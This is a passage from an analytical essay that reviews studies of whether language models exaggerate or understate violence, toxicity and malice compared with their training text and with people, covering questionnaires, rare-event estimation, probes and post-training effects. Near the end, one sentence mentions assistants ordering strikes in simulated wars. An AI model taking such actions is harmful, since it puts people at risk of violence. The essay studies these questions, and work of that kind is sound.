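The study shows that likelihood rankings and generated answers can disagree, as we would expect from how the methods work. To show that a model has a hidden violent tendency, researchers would need a result that holds when wording and length change, and evidence that the tendency affects what the model writes under realistic conditions.

### How people answer the questionnaire

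The results should also be compared with people's answers, since people choose violence fairly often on this questionnaire. Myers and Gao mention in an appendix that adults respond violently 25% of the time, but they don't use the figure as a baseline. It comes from *Do Violent Attitude Measures Assess Evaluative Attitudes Toward Violence?* (Nunes, Pedneault and colleagues, 2023), which studied 342 men in Canada and the United States.

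*A More Thorough Test of the Effect of Attitudes Toward Violence* (Perrault, Pedneault and Nunes, 2022) gives fuller results for 526 men from the same two countries. Some first read a message against violence, some read one in favour of fighting back in self-defence, and the rest were a control group.

| Group | Average share of conflicts with a violent response | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
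| Message against violence | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Control | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Message in favour of self-defence | 0.34 | 0.27 |

The average man in the control group responded violently to about three of the ten conflicts. The models that always chose a passive option were much less violent than that. The men also varied a lot. If each man had the same 32% chance of responding violently to every conflict, independently, the standard deviation of their proportions of violent responses would be $\sqrt{0.32\times0.68/10}=0.15$, about half the actual figure. A model that gave three violent responses every time would match the men's average but not their variation.

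These averages can't serve directly as a baseline for Myers and Gao's percentages. The original procedure gives people two chances to respond violently, which *The Violence Propensity Vignette Questionnaire (VPVQ)* (Nunes, Hermann and colleagues, 2018) illustrates with a scene in a bar. A man flirts with your girlfriend or wife as if you weren't there, and you choose a response. He then turns his back on you, tells her that you're a loser and asks her to dance, and you choose again. The prompt that Myers and Gao print contains only the first part. The questionnaire also counts threats as violent, along with shoving and hitting, so its rates are higher than they would be under the definition used here for continuations.

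A fair comparison would give people and models both steps of the questionnaire, with the same options in a random order. Researchers could label each option with a single letter and record the model's probability for each letter, so that all the answers are the same length. The personas should match the human sample. The published averages come from men, mostly young adults in Perrault and colleagues' sample, while a third of Myers and Gao's personas were 15 years old. Comparing the full distribution of answers for each conflict would be better than comparing averages, because a model's answers could match the overall 32% even if the personas hit people who jump a queue and ignored men who grab someone's partner.

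Even then, the comparison would be between what people and models choose on a form. *Do Evaluative Attitudes Toward Violence Affect Violent Behavior?* (Nunes, Pedneault and Hermann, 2022) notes as a limitation that selecting a violent response is different from carrying it out. In the 2018 work, violent answers were strongly associated with men's own reports of past fights, but only weakly and inconsistently with prisoners' convictions for violence.

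### Outputs too rare to sample

Sampling works much worse for stories about ordinary days, where violence is rare. If 1,000 continuations contain no killings, the 95% upper limit on the model's rate is about three in 1,000, which is over 20,000 times the real homicide rate per person-day. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) describes this problem for rare events in general. When an event's probability is far less than one divided by the number of samples, the observed rate is almost always zero, whether the true probability is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$.

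One solution is importance sampling, in which researchers make the event more common and then correct for having done so. They could add a hint to the opening, such as "This story ends in violence", and generate continuations from that. If $p(y)$ is the probability of continuation $y$ without the hint and $q(y)$ its probability with the hint, the rate without the hint is

$$P(\text{violence})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\mathbf{1}_{\text{violent}}(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right].$$

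Suppose that 400 of 1,000 hinted continuations are violent, and that each of those is 100,000 times as likely with the hint as without it. The estimated probability of violence without the hint is then $0.4\times10^{-5}$, or four in a million. Sampling without the hint would take about 250,000 continuations to find one violent one. In practice, the ratios vary enormously between long texts, so a few continuations can dominate the estimate. The estimate will also tend to be too low if the hint produces bar fights but hardly ever poisonings.

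Multilevel splitting divides a rare event into stages that are each more common. Suppose one ordinary-day story in 20 reaches a quarrel, one quarrel in 50 turns physical, and one physical fight in 1,000 ends in a death. Multiplying these gives a probability of one in a million. Researchers could generate 10,000 continuations each from the start, from the points where quarrels began, and from the points where fights began. They would see about ten deaths in these 30,000 continuations, whereas sampling only from the start would take about ten million to produce as many. This estimate would miss a killing that came without a quarrel, so the stages have to cover every route to the event.

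*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to a model's internal activity instead of its text. It estimates how often, over many possible inputs, a particular token is the model's top prediction, for probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$. The method starts with a population of internal states, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes varied copies of them and repeats until some produce it. The paper compares this with quadratic logit decomposition, which splits each internal state into a part that favours the token and a remainder, then combines parts from different inputs to turn 1,000 real states into a million artificial ones. Quadratic logit decomposition assumes the two parts are independent, and it tends to overestimate rare events when they aren't.

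The better method depended on how heavily overestimates and underestimates were penalized. When the penalties were roughly equal, splitting did better on two of the three models and nearly tied on the other. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because it tended to overestimate. That tendency suits a safety check, where missing a danger is the worse mistake, but it would be a serious flaw in a study of whether models exaggerate violence.

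Parulekar and Liu tested single tokens in transformers with one, two or four layers, but a killing in a story can take a paragraph and be worded in many ways. Hints and stages are easier to use for whole stories. Because these events are so rare, though, people would still have to read every text that a classifier flags.

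## Whether models exaggerate the violence in their training text

In the pub example, the base model amplified violence by giving an attack a probability of 25%, when 20% of the passages in its training text contained one. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026), a commentary, argues that models amplify biases in general, typically beyond both their training data and the people who wrote it. Comparing a model with its training data is different from comparing it with people, because a model that reproduced the rate of violence in its text exactly could still predict more violence than people do.

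### What training should produce

A model that minimises its loss should match its training text on average, but it can do that and still be wrong about particular openings. Suppose that 10% of openings are tense and lead to violence 30% of the time, while the other 90% are quiet and lead to violence 1% of the time. The overall rate is 3.9%. A weak model that makes poor use of the opening might move both predictions halfway towards that average:

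| | Text | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Tense openings | 30% | 17% |
| Quiet openings | 1% | 2.5% |
| All openings | 3.9% | 3.9% |

A study would find that this model more than doubles the violence in its text if all the openings were quiet, but understates it if they were all tense.

Training also does little to correct errors about rare events. By the loss formula from the pub example, a model that predicts 25% when the text's rate is 20% has an average loss 0.0070 above the minimum. A model that predicts one in 1,000 when the text's rate is one in 10,000 exaggerates tenfold, but its average loss is only 0.0007 above the minimum. A tenfold underestimate adds even less, about 0.00014. This weak correction makes errors about rare violence likely, but it isn't a reason to expect exaggeration in particular.

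One controlled experiment found errors in the opposite direction. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, trained a version of GPT-2 on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as an artificial language in which they could calculate every sentence's probability. They then trained new models on a million sentences of that language and tested them on 500,000 others. The new models gave the test sentences too little probability, especially the rarer ones. The missing probability went to garbled sentences rather than to common ones. More training data reduced the problem but did not remove it.

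A rare sentence doesn't necessarily describe a rare event, since even a common event has many rare wordings. The effect on violence depends on whether violent sentences are more unusual than peaceful ones. Suppose that 20% of sentences after some opening are violent, and that a model underestimates the probability of violent sentences by 30% and of peaceful ones by 10%. Among the sentences that make sense, the violent share then falls to about 16%. The violent share would rise if the peaceful sentences were more unusual. The models in this experiment were also tiny by current standards, and today's base models learn from far more text.

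### Short openings and long outputs

A fragment such as "The person is" could come from a first-aid guide, a court report or a novel. A well-fitted model should average over all these kinds of text, so a short opening doesn't cause amplification by itself, though it makes the wrong comparison easy to choose. Most walks home in fiction happen partway through a book, but a model given only a sentence about someone walking home may treat it as the start of a document, and a document that starts that way could well be a crime report. The model would then describe attacks after such sentences more often than the training text does on average, even if it had made no mistake.

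Models can amplify violence when they write long outputs. In training, a model predicts the next word of text that people wrote, but in use it continues its own text. If an early sentence is slightly too violent, everything after it continues from that sentence. Suppose that in the training text a fight breaks out after 1% of peaceful sentences, and peace returns after 20% of violent ones. In the long run, about 4.8% of sentences are violent. If the model starts fights at the same rate but ends them half as often, after 10% of violent sentences, the figure rises to about 9.1%. The share of continuations that contain a fight would hardly change, so counting those continuations would miss this amplification.

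Mahapatra (2026) proposes such a mechanism for style in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*. The study compared how often 24 features, such as headers, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", appeared in models' outputs and in human text. For the open models OLMo and Pythia, the human text was a sample of their own training corpora. OLMo-1B, a small base model, produced the features on average about eight times as often as they appeared in its corpus. Mahapatra attributes this partly to the fact that a header or a numbered list makes more of the same likely, so the output stays in that style.

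But Mahapatra attributes most of the effect to a change of context. The prompts called for explanations, which contain more headers than novels do, while the baseline covered every kind of document. Amplification as defined here requires comparing the model and its corpus in the same contexts, so this effect doesn't qualify. The study also sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which favours common choices, and its averages were unstable. Pythia-410M averaged 1.13 times its corpus, but a model of the same design that Mahapatra trained from scratch averaged 0.63 times. If the rate of violence also depended on context, a model asked for explanations could easily produce less violence than its corpus contains, because its outputs would include fewer stories.

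*Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) compared OLMo-7B's output about food and clothing in 110 cultures with its training data. The model favoured items that were extremely common in the data, whichever culture the prompt named. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) describes a similar "winner-take-all" pattern in GPT-4 Turbo, though that model is an assistant and its training text is not public. A model biased towards whatever is common would exaggerate violence where violence is already the usual outcome, as after "He pulled the trigger and", and understate it almost everywhere else.

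### Dying, breathing and being murdered

The best-known evidence that models exaggerate violence is in Shwartz and Choi's *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (2020). They used American statistics to estimate how often about twenty things that people do, or that happen to them, occur in a lifetime. To estimate how often text mentions each one, they counted verbs after "person is" in the web collection that Gordon and Van Durme had used. They then gave fragments such as "The person is" to BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 and recorded each model's score for each verb. BERT and RoBERTa fill in a blank using the words on both sides of it, while GPT-2 predicts the next word, as current chatbots do.

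Shwartz and Choi compared each set of scores with real life using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. The divergence was 2.94 for the web text, 3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for BERT and GPT-2. They concluded that models exaggerate rare events even more than text does. They suggested that BERT overestimates how often people die because Wikipedia has so many articles about dead people, and that RoBERTa overestimates how often people are murdered or arrested because it was trained on newsworthy events from the web.

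The frequencies in the paper's appendix give a more mixed picture. These are each action's share of the total:

| Action | Real life | Web text | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 53% | 9.2% | 17% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Breathing | 24% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 0.03% |
| Dying | Under 1 in a billion | 15.5% | 3.7% | 16.6% | 1.4% |
| Being murdered | Under 1 in a billion | 3.0% | 5.2% | 7.9% | 0.1% |

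Murder is far more common in the text than in real life, and all three models also rate it far too high. Relative to the text, BERT and RoBERTa amplify murder by 0.57 and 1.02 in log-odds, while GPT-2 gives it a much smaller share. GPT-2's share is hard to interpret because the actions in the published table account for only about 4% of its total. The rest probably belongs to talking, which is in the paper's word list but not in the table. Among the actions in the table, murder makes up 3.2% of GPT-2's total and 3.4% of the web text's. GPT-2, the only one of the three models that works like a current base model, therefore shows no amplification of murder. For dying, only RoBERTa exceeds the text, and only slightly.

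The divergence scores reveal even less about violence. The figures for RoBERTa and GPT-2 fit the version of the formula that weights each action by its real frequency:

$$D=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $p_i$ is an action's share in real life and $q_i$ its share in the text or the model's scores. Murder's real share is about $1.6\times10^{-12}$, so its own term in the sum is less than a billionth. The scores mostly reflect how badly each source underrates thinking and breathing. BERT's 3.77 is also puzzling, because its shares for thinking, breathing and blinking are all closer to real life than those of the web text.

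The comparison itself also has problems. None of the three models learned from the web collection, so a difference between a model and the collection could come from the choice of text. Shwartz and Choi acknowledge that the models' scores aren't frequencies or probabilities, and for each verb they kept the highest score from several fragments. Their category for being murdered also includes the word "killed", which covers people who died in car crashes. Hardly anyone writes "The person is breathing" except in first-aid instructions, so even a perfect model of the text would continue that opening in ways that don't reflect ordinary life.

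Shwartz and Choi also asked models what happened after ordinary events. When the event was a man turning on a tap, the largest GPT-2 wrote in one run that his blood "was sprayed everywhere", but with two other sampling methods it wrote about water. A few outputs can't show whether violent endings are more common in the model's writing than in its training text.

### Larger models and typical colours

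Colours allow a cleaner test of whether models copy reporting bias, because people agree about them. In *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021), online workers rated how often 521 common objects appear in each of 11 colours. For objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, the colour mentioned most often with the object in Google's collection of books was right only 44% of the time. RoBERTa was right 43% of the time and GPT-2 40%, even with each model's best result from several prompts. The models' colour predictions also matched the text more closely than they matched people's ratings. These small models therefore reproduced almost all of the bias in text and amplified it at most a little.

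When Liu and colleagues gave larger models five worked examples before each question, GPT-3 answered correctly for about 82% of single-colour objects and PaLM for about 81%. Some of the improvement came from the prompt, since the largest PaLM's accuracy on these objects was 53% without the examples. The trend within the PaLM family is more informative, because its models differ mainly in size. Over all the objects, the correlation between the models' answers and people's ratings rose from 0.53 for the smallest PaLM to 0.66 for the largest, while the correlation with the book counts changed little, from 0.62 to 0.60.

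This is good evidence that a large model doesn't have to repeat the most common phrase in its text. It is weaker evidence about amplification, since Liu and colleagues compared the models with word pairs in books, not with their training data. Longer passages in that data may state the usual colours plainly. Liu and colleagues also asked what colour "most" bananas are, whereas tests of violent continuations usually don't call for such a generalisation.

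Colour may also be an unusually easy case. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), a study of models trained on images and captions, sets colours aside because they combine in a regular way. A black shoe and a black horse are roughly the same colour, so a model can learn "black" from one and apply it to the other. The study focuses on harder concepts, such as "before", since the time before a game looks nothing like the time before an exam. Quarrels seem closer to these harder concepts. A model can't infer much about how often brothers' quarrels over a will turn violent from how often colleagues' quarrels over a parking space do, and people rarely write about quarrels that end peacefully.

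### Telling unlikely events from impossible ones

Most of the evidence suggests that base models can tell likely events from unlikely ones, at least roughly. If they couldn't, we would expect large errors about violence. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, wrote 70 phrases with endings that ranged from the ordinary to the inconceivable, such as baking a cake inside an oven, an air fryer, a freezer or a sigh. The probabilities from GPT-2 and Llama 3 models separated the categories and predicted people's ratings of how likely each event was. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) reports that a direction in models' internal activity separates probable from improbable sentences and correlates well with people's judgements.

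Language models are worse at judging which of two events is more plausible when both are possible. *Event knowledge in large language models* tested whether five base models gave a higher probability to the more plausible of two sentences. They did so in 93 to 98% of pairs like "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", but in only 74 to 84% of pairs like "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", where people scored 95%. The particular words in a sentence affected its probability more than its plausibility did. Predicting violence mostly means comparing events that are both possible, since a quarrel can end in a fight or a handshake.

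Language models could exaggerate violence by relying too much on related words. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested base models on pairs where the impossible sentence used a word related to the subject and the possible one didn't. For example, a car might get a parking ticket from "the brake" or from "the explorer". Every model preferred the impossible sentence at least half the time, and larger models did no better. In a story that mentions a knife, words about stabbing are related to the opening, while a peaceful ending may involve something unrelated, such as a phone call. A model that relies too much on related words could therefore produce too many stabbings. The researchers didn't test this, and they used only 154 English pairs and 57 Chinese pairs for this comparison. Human writers also tend to have characters use the knives they mention,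 so a model would be exaggerating only if it produced more stabbings than similar stories in its training text contain.

None of these experiments measures how often models describe violence. A model could rank a handshake above a stabbing every time and still describe stabbings ten times as often as its training text does.

### Toxic text as a stand-in

No published study seems to have given a current base model openings from its own training text and compared how often violence follows in the model's continuations and in the original text. Researchers have made a similar comparison for toxicity. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on its Gopher models, reports that text the models generated without a prompt was less toxic than their training text.

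Results for GPT-2 are similar. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) found a 33% chance that at least one of 25 unprompted GPT-2 outputs would be toxic. Solving $1-(1-q)^{25}=0.33$ gives a rate of about 1.6% per output. The same scorer rated 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training text as toxic. Both comparisons are imperfect. GPT-2's outputs were at most 20 tokens long, much shorter than the documents, and the sampling method discarded the least likely words. Neither result supports amplification, but toxicity scores measure rudeness more than violence.

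In the main part of their work, Gehman and colleagues split 100,000 sentences from web text in half, so each opening has a human-written ending. These endings are a poor baseline because of how the sentences were chosen. To get enough toxic examples, the researchers took equal numbers from four ranges of toxicity, which made half of the sentences toxic. Only 21,888 of the openings were toxic, so at least 28,112 of the 50,000 toxic sentences began harmlessly. Those make up at least 36% of all the harmless openings, and most of them must have toxic endings.

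The 36% figure would be far lower in ordinary text. If toxic sentences were as common there as toxic documents are in the source corpus (2.1%), weighting the sentences to match that rate would reduce the figure to about 1.2%. A model that wrote toxic endings after 10% of harmless openings would then produce them about eight times as often as people do, although it would look much less toxic than people without the correction.

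Gehman and colleagues didn't intend to measure amplification, and their results are hard to compare with human writing. Each opening has only one human ending, so a fair comparison needs GPT-3's rate of toxic text per attempt. GPT-3 wrote at least one toxic text in 25 attempts for half of the harmless openings. The rate per attempt would be 2.7% if every opening carried the same risk, but 50% if half the openings always led to toxic text and the rest never did.

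Models seem to match the toxicity of an opening more closely than people do. In *GLaM* (2021), a Google report that used the same sentences, the model's endings became more toxic as the openings did, while the human endings became slightly less toxic. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), which covers several languages, reports a correlation of 0.65 between the toxicity of openings and continuations for base models. The correlation for Gehman and colleagues' human endings was −0.08. Part of the difference comes from choosing sentences by their total toxicity, because a toxic sentence with a harmless first half needs a toxic second half. But models also tend to repeat phrases from their prompts, which could make them continue an insult where a person would not.

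Following the opening closely can also reduce toxicity. Larger Gopher models wrote more toxic text than smaller ones after toxic openings, but toxicity no longer rose with size when the researchers began the prompt with a description of a respectful conversation. A large base model might likewise add fights to a story that begins with a fight and leave them out of a story that begins with a picnic, without much change in the average amount of violence across its stories.

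### Hateful and violent completions

The closest test of violence in recent base models is HAVOC, a set of 10,376 openings from web pages that Mendu and colleagues built alongside their audit of web text. They gave the openings to six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model wrote up to 200 tokens, and GPT-4o judged the result. These are the average shares judged to promote hate or violence:

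| Opening | Judged harmful |
|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.98% |
| Neutral discussion of a harmful subject | 7.27% |
| Harmful | 64.82% |

GPT-4o judged each opening and completion together, so it could have labelled a text harmful because of its opening alone. The last figure therefore doesn't mean that 65% of the completions were harmful. The first figure could be all false alarms, since GPT-4o's false-alarm rate was about 2% on the expert-labelled pages and is unknown on ordinary ones. The category also excludes neutral reports of violence, so a model could neutrally describe a stabbing in every completion and still score zero.

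The percentages are also hard to interpret as rates because the models used greedy sampling, which can hide violence that is divided among many wordings. The openings weren't typical of web text either, because Mendu and colleagues chose snippets for their connection to a harm, then had a language model cut each one where stopping would create the greatest risk of a harmful completion. That suits a safety test, but the original endings were probably harmful unusually often too. The researchers had those endings but didn't report how GPT-4o judged them. If it would have judged 80% of the original texts with harmful openings to be harmful, the models made the text milder, but if the figure was 40%, they made it considerably worse.

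## How training after pretraining changes violent predictions

Assistants seem to underestimate hostility rather than treat violence as normal. In several studies, they attribute less malice to others than people do and write stories with warmer relationships. Post-training could explain this, but most of these studies compare assistants only with people and not with their own base models, so part of the gap could already have existed after pretraining.

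### Penalties and sharpening

Post-training could reduce violence by penalising it. In a common form of reinforcement learning, developers train the model to maximise its average reward minus $\beta$ times its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model, which discourages large changes. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each continuation by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If every violent continuation earns $r_V$ and every other one earns $r_N$, then

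$$\ell_{\text{assistant}}-\ell_{\text{base}}=\frac{r_V-r_N}{\beta}.$$

A fixed penalty therefore lowers the log-odds of violence by the same amount after every opening.

Post-training could also concentrate the model's probability on whatever outcome was already the most likely. This sharpening works like a lower temperature. If we treat violence and peace as two single outcomes, it multiplies the log-odds by a constant $k$ greater than 1:

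$$\ell_{\text{assistant}}=k\,\ell_{\text{base}}.$$

In the pub example, the chance of an attack fell from 25% in the base model to 2% in the assistant. A penalty of 2.79 in log-odds would produce that fall, and so would sharpening with $k=3.54$. After more dangerous openings, the predictions are very different:

| Base model's probability of violence | After the penalty | After sharpening |
|---|---|---|
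| 25% | 2% | 2% |
| 60% | 8% | 81% |
| 90% | 36% | Over 99.9% |

Either mechanism could therefore produce a low rate of violence after quiet openings. To tell them apart, researchers need openings that usually lead to violence.

There is good evidence that sharpening happens. Jang and colleagues measured it at each stage of OLMo 2's post-training, with tasks such as giving one answer 70% of the time and another 30%. The average distance from the requested distribution was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after training on example conversations, 0.41 after training on preferences and 0.44 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Extra training doesn't always increase this distance. Qwen 2.5's base model scored 0.20 and the assistant scored 0.54, but a version of the base model trained on trillions of further tokens that weren't instructions scored 0.17.

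People's ratings may be part of the cause. According to The Decoder's *Verbalized Sampling is a simple prompt technique*, researchers found that people who judge AI answers consistently prefer familiar, typical ones, so training on their preferences makes outputs less varied. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* reports that models with preference training have less varied concepts than base models or models trained only on instructions. However, Jang and colleagues also found sharpening in a Mistral model whose developers describe no preference training, so preferences can't be the only cause.

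### Why would a doctor report a fraud?

*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence about malice. It uses a story in which a physician bills an insurer for services nobody provided. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either tells nobody or reports it to the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a national newspaper. Readers rate 12 statements about Bauer's motives on a six-point scale. Three statements are about duty, three about concern for others, three about self-interest, and three about a wish to harm or humiliate others or make them look bad.

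The human ratings came from earlier experiments by Brotzeller and colleagues. In one, 125 people read the story as something they had learned about directly, and in the other, 742 people read it as something they had heard about later. Wu and Shi gave both versions to Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google, and to four recent Claude models, each playing 200 invented people per ending. They also included results for five older models from their previous study. When Bauer reported the fraud, the models' average ratings differed from people's by these amounts:

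| Models | Wish to harm | Self-interest | Concern for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.47 to 0.97 lower | 0.87 to 1.24 lower | 0.87 to 1.16 higher |
| Four Claude models | 0.08 to 1.71 lower | 0.10 to 1.46 lower | 0.59 to 1.59 higher |
| Five older models | 0.69 to 2.35 lower | 0.56 to 1.89 lower | 0.59 to 2.40 higher |

Gemma's range for the wish to harm also covers the ending in which Bauer tells nobody. The models' ratings weren't always favorable. When Bauer kept quiet, Gemma rated him lower than people did on all four motives, including duty and concern for others. Both the models and people rated the wish to harm highest when he went to the newspaper.

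### Is the malice missing or suppressed?

A low rating could mean that the model represents little malice in Bauer, or that it represents the malice but post-training suppresses it in the answer. Myers and Gao assumed something like suppression when their models' likelihood rankings did not match the models' peaceful choices. Wu and Shi tested this for motives by training linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activity. The probes' training texts described 70 everyday events, each in four versions that differed only in the stated motive.

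They applied the probes to Gemma at the point where it was about to give its rating, and put the internal reading and the rating on the same scale. On this scale, 1 is the average for texts that state the motive outright, and 0 is the average for texts that state an opposing motive. These were the results when Bauer reported to the compliance office:

| Motive | Internal reading | Rating |
|---|---|---|
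| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |

For the two selfish or hostile motives, the internal readings didn't differ significantly from the ratings, so Wu and Shi conclude that the internal signal for malice is weak and that the rating roughly matches it. For the two kinder motives, the ratings were well above the internal readings. Gemma even rated Bauer's duty higher than it rated duty in texts that state it explicitly.

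The probe can detect malice, so a weak reading is informative. When the story said that Bauer wanted to harm his colleague, the internal reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. A sentence that only gave him a reason for resentment raised the internal reading by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20.

Wu and Shi also changed Gemma's internal activity directly. They took the average difference between its activity on texts with malicious motives and on texts with dutiful ones, and added 88% of that difference while Gemma was answering. This raised Gemma's average rating of the wish to harm to the human level, and its average rating of self-interest nearly to the human level. But it also made Gemma exaggerate Bauer's concern for others even more, so the change didn't reproduce people's judgements as a whole.

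The evidence against suppression has limits. In the two main comparisons, the internal readings for the wish to harm were 0.12 and 0.15 above the ratings, as we would expect if the model were suppressing something. The differences weren't statistically significant, but that doesn't prove there was no suppression. The probe also reads only one direction in the model's activity, so it could miss malice that the model represents in another way. Wu and Shi examined the internal activity of only one model, with 12 billion parameters. The larger Claude models gave similar ratings, but perhaps for different reasons.

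The study also can't show that post-training removed the malice. Wu and Shi considered their comparison with Gemma's base model uninformative because the base model's ratings barely distinguished texts with opposite motives (0.45 to 0.50 points apart, compared with 2.32 to 2.71 for the assistant). The base model's internal readings of malice were no higher than the assistant's, which is weak evidence that the signal may have been low before post-training.

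### What people and Gemma write without a list of motives

Rating scales suggest motives that a reader might not have considered. Wu and Shi therefore also used a study in which 201 people explained in their own words why an insurance employee, Stephan or Stephanie, had acted after learning that colleagues had misled customers. Given the same story, Gemma completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each of four endings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 coded all the answers without being told who had written them.

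| | Answers naming a wish to harm, embarrass or take revenge on colleagues |
|---|---|
| People | 8.5 to 16.3% |
| Gemma | 0 to 1% |
| Gemma, with a sentence about an unrelated event | 0 to 7% |
| Gemma, with a sentence giving a grudge | 55 to 93% |

If people name malice 10% of the time and Gemma 1%, the gap in log-odds is 2.4. The human figures are rough because they come from only four to eight people per ending. The results with the grudge show that Gemma can readily write about malice, so a general refusal to mention it can't explain the gap.

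Sharpening could explain some of it. The amount of sharpening in the pub example would turn a 10% chance into 0.04%, so a motive that one person in ten names would almost disappear. When the employee kept quiet, 81% of people named self-interest and all of Gemma's completions did, which fits this explanation. But when the employee reported internally or to the regulator, 72 to 74% of people named duty. Sharpening should have made that answer nearly universal in Gemma's completions, yet only 35% of them named duty. Gemma named concern for others more often than people did (87% against 49% for internal reports). The wording may have contributed, since "because he wanted to" leads more naturally to "protect the customers" than to "do his duty".

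We also can't check these results against a correct answer, because the employee and the doctor are fictional. Gemma's predictions are more charitable than people's, but people may be too suspicious. Most people approve of reporting a fraud, so we would need other stories, such as a quarrel between neighbours, to find out whether Gemma's predictions are as charitable when the characters behave less admirably.

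Attributing malice differs from predicting violence, since most people who want to embarrass a colleague never hit one, and a soldier can shoot at someone without bearing them any ill will. How often a model attributes malice can still affect how much violence it predicts. If it gives characters hostile motives a tenth as often as people do, and violence in its stories always starts with such a motive, it will write a tenth as much violence unless its hostile characters are more likely to be violent. A model's own conduct is a separate matter, as assistants that order strikes in simulated wars illustrate.

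### Warmer and more similar stories

Stories give assistants more freedom to introduce conflict, but the ones they write are often gentle. In *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures*, Nonaka and Perry (2025) compared about 1,000 science-fiction stories by four models with 168 human ones from Project Gutenberg. They divided each story into short passages and used a classifier to label the tone of each passage as positive or negative. A relationship between two characters scored +1 if the passages they appeared in together were mostly positive, and −1 if mostly negative.

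| Writer | Average relationship score | Equivalent share of positive relationships |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.061 | 47% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.235 | 62% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.312 | 66% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.374 | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 0.659 | 83% |

The human stories also varied more than the models' stories. But the score measures the tone of a scene rather than how the characters treat each other, so two friends escaping from a burning spaceship could count as enemies. A model could also write about a friendly crew that kills a hundred aliens. Counting the fights and deaths in each story would measure violence better.

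The choice of human stories may also explain some of the difference. They came from Project Gutenberg, which mostly has older books, and science fiction has changed since those were written. Nonaka and Perry also excluded stories with few characters or few connections between them, which removed about a third of the human stories but hardly any of the models'. The models are old, and because the study included no base models, we can't attribute the warmth to post-training.

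*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) studied newer models and looked for the cause in their training data. Hamilton and Mimno asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small OLMo model for 20,000 stories, using five versions of the request "Write a story". Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words. About half contained "lighthouse", and about a quarter had a character called Elias. The name Elias appeared 900 times as often as in a collection of contemporary novels.

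OLMo 3's training data is public, so Hamilton and Mimno could search it. The 11 words were rare in its pretraining text. In post-training, the share of stories with at least one of them rose at each stage:

| Stage | Stories | Share with one of the 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| Example conversations | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| Preferences | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

The words are therefore more concentrated in the later stages, including the preference data, but even there they appear in a small minority of stories. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that frequency in the data can't explain why the words dominate the output. They suggest that post-training may favour the "safest" stories, since many of the others contain adult content or copyrighted characters, but they leave testing this to future work.

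If it is right, assistants could avoid violence in stories without any training aimed at violence, because a lighthouse keeper's quiet evening is a safe choice. But the study didn't count violence, and a story about a lighthouse keeper can still be violent. The repetition is another reason to test many different openings, since a rate of violence near zero might apply only to "Write a story" and not to a request for a story about two brothers outside a bar.

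### Real and generated posts

Social media allows a closer comparison, because researchers can ask a model to write a post where a real one exists. In *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations*, Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo (2025) removed comments from Reddit threads about the 2016 US election. They had GPT-4 write replacements, giving it the threads and, in one condition, the original commenters' earlier comments. At most about 1% of GPT-4's comments counted as violent.

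Cirulli and colleagues report no equivalent figure for the real comments, so this doesn't show that GPT-4 was less violent than the people it replaced. GPT-4 also labeled the comments, and the example of "violent" language in its instructions was a sexual insult. The evidence that GPT-4 expressed less disagreement is stronger. In the forum supporting Donald Trump, 22.3% of users' earlier comments opposed him, but opposition almost disappeared when GPT-4 imitated those users. Even when the researchers gave it an invented history that strongly opposed the forum's candidate, fewer than 30% of its comments opposed the candidate.

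*Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested four assistants on 23,100 real posts and comments about climate change. The assistants either replied to each one or continued it as if they were its author. A classifier labelled the emotions, and most of the output had less intense anger and fear than the originals. Replies were calmer than continuations. Gemma was a partial exception. Its continuations of angry Reddit comments were also angry 34% of the time, and its continuations of other comments were often angry too.

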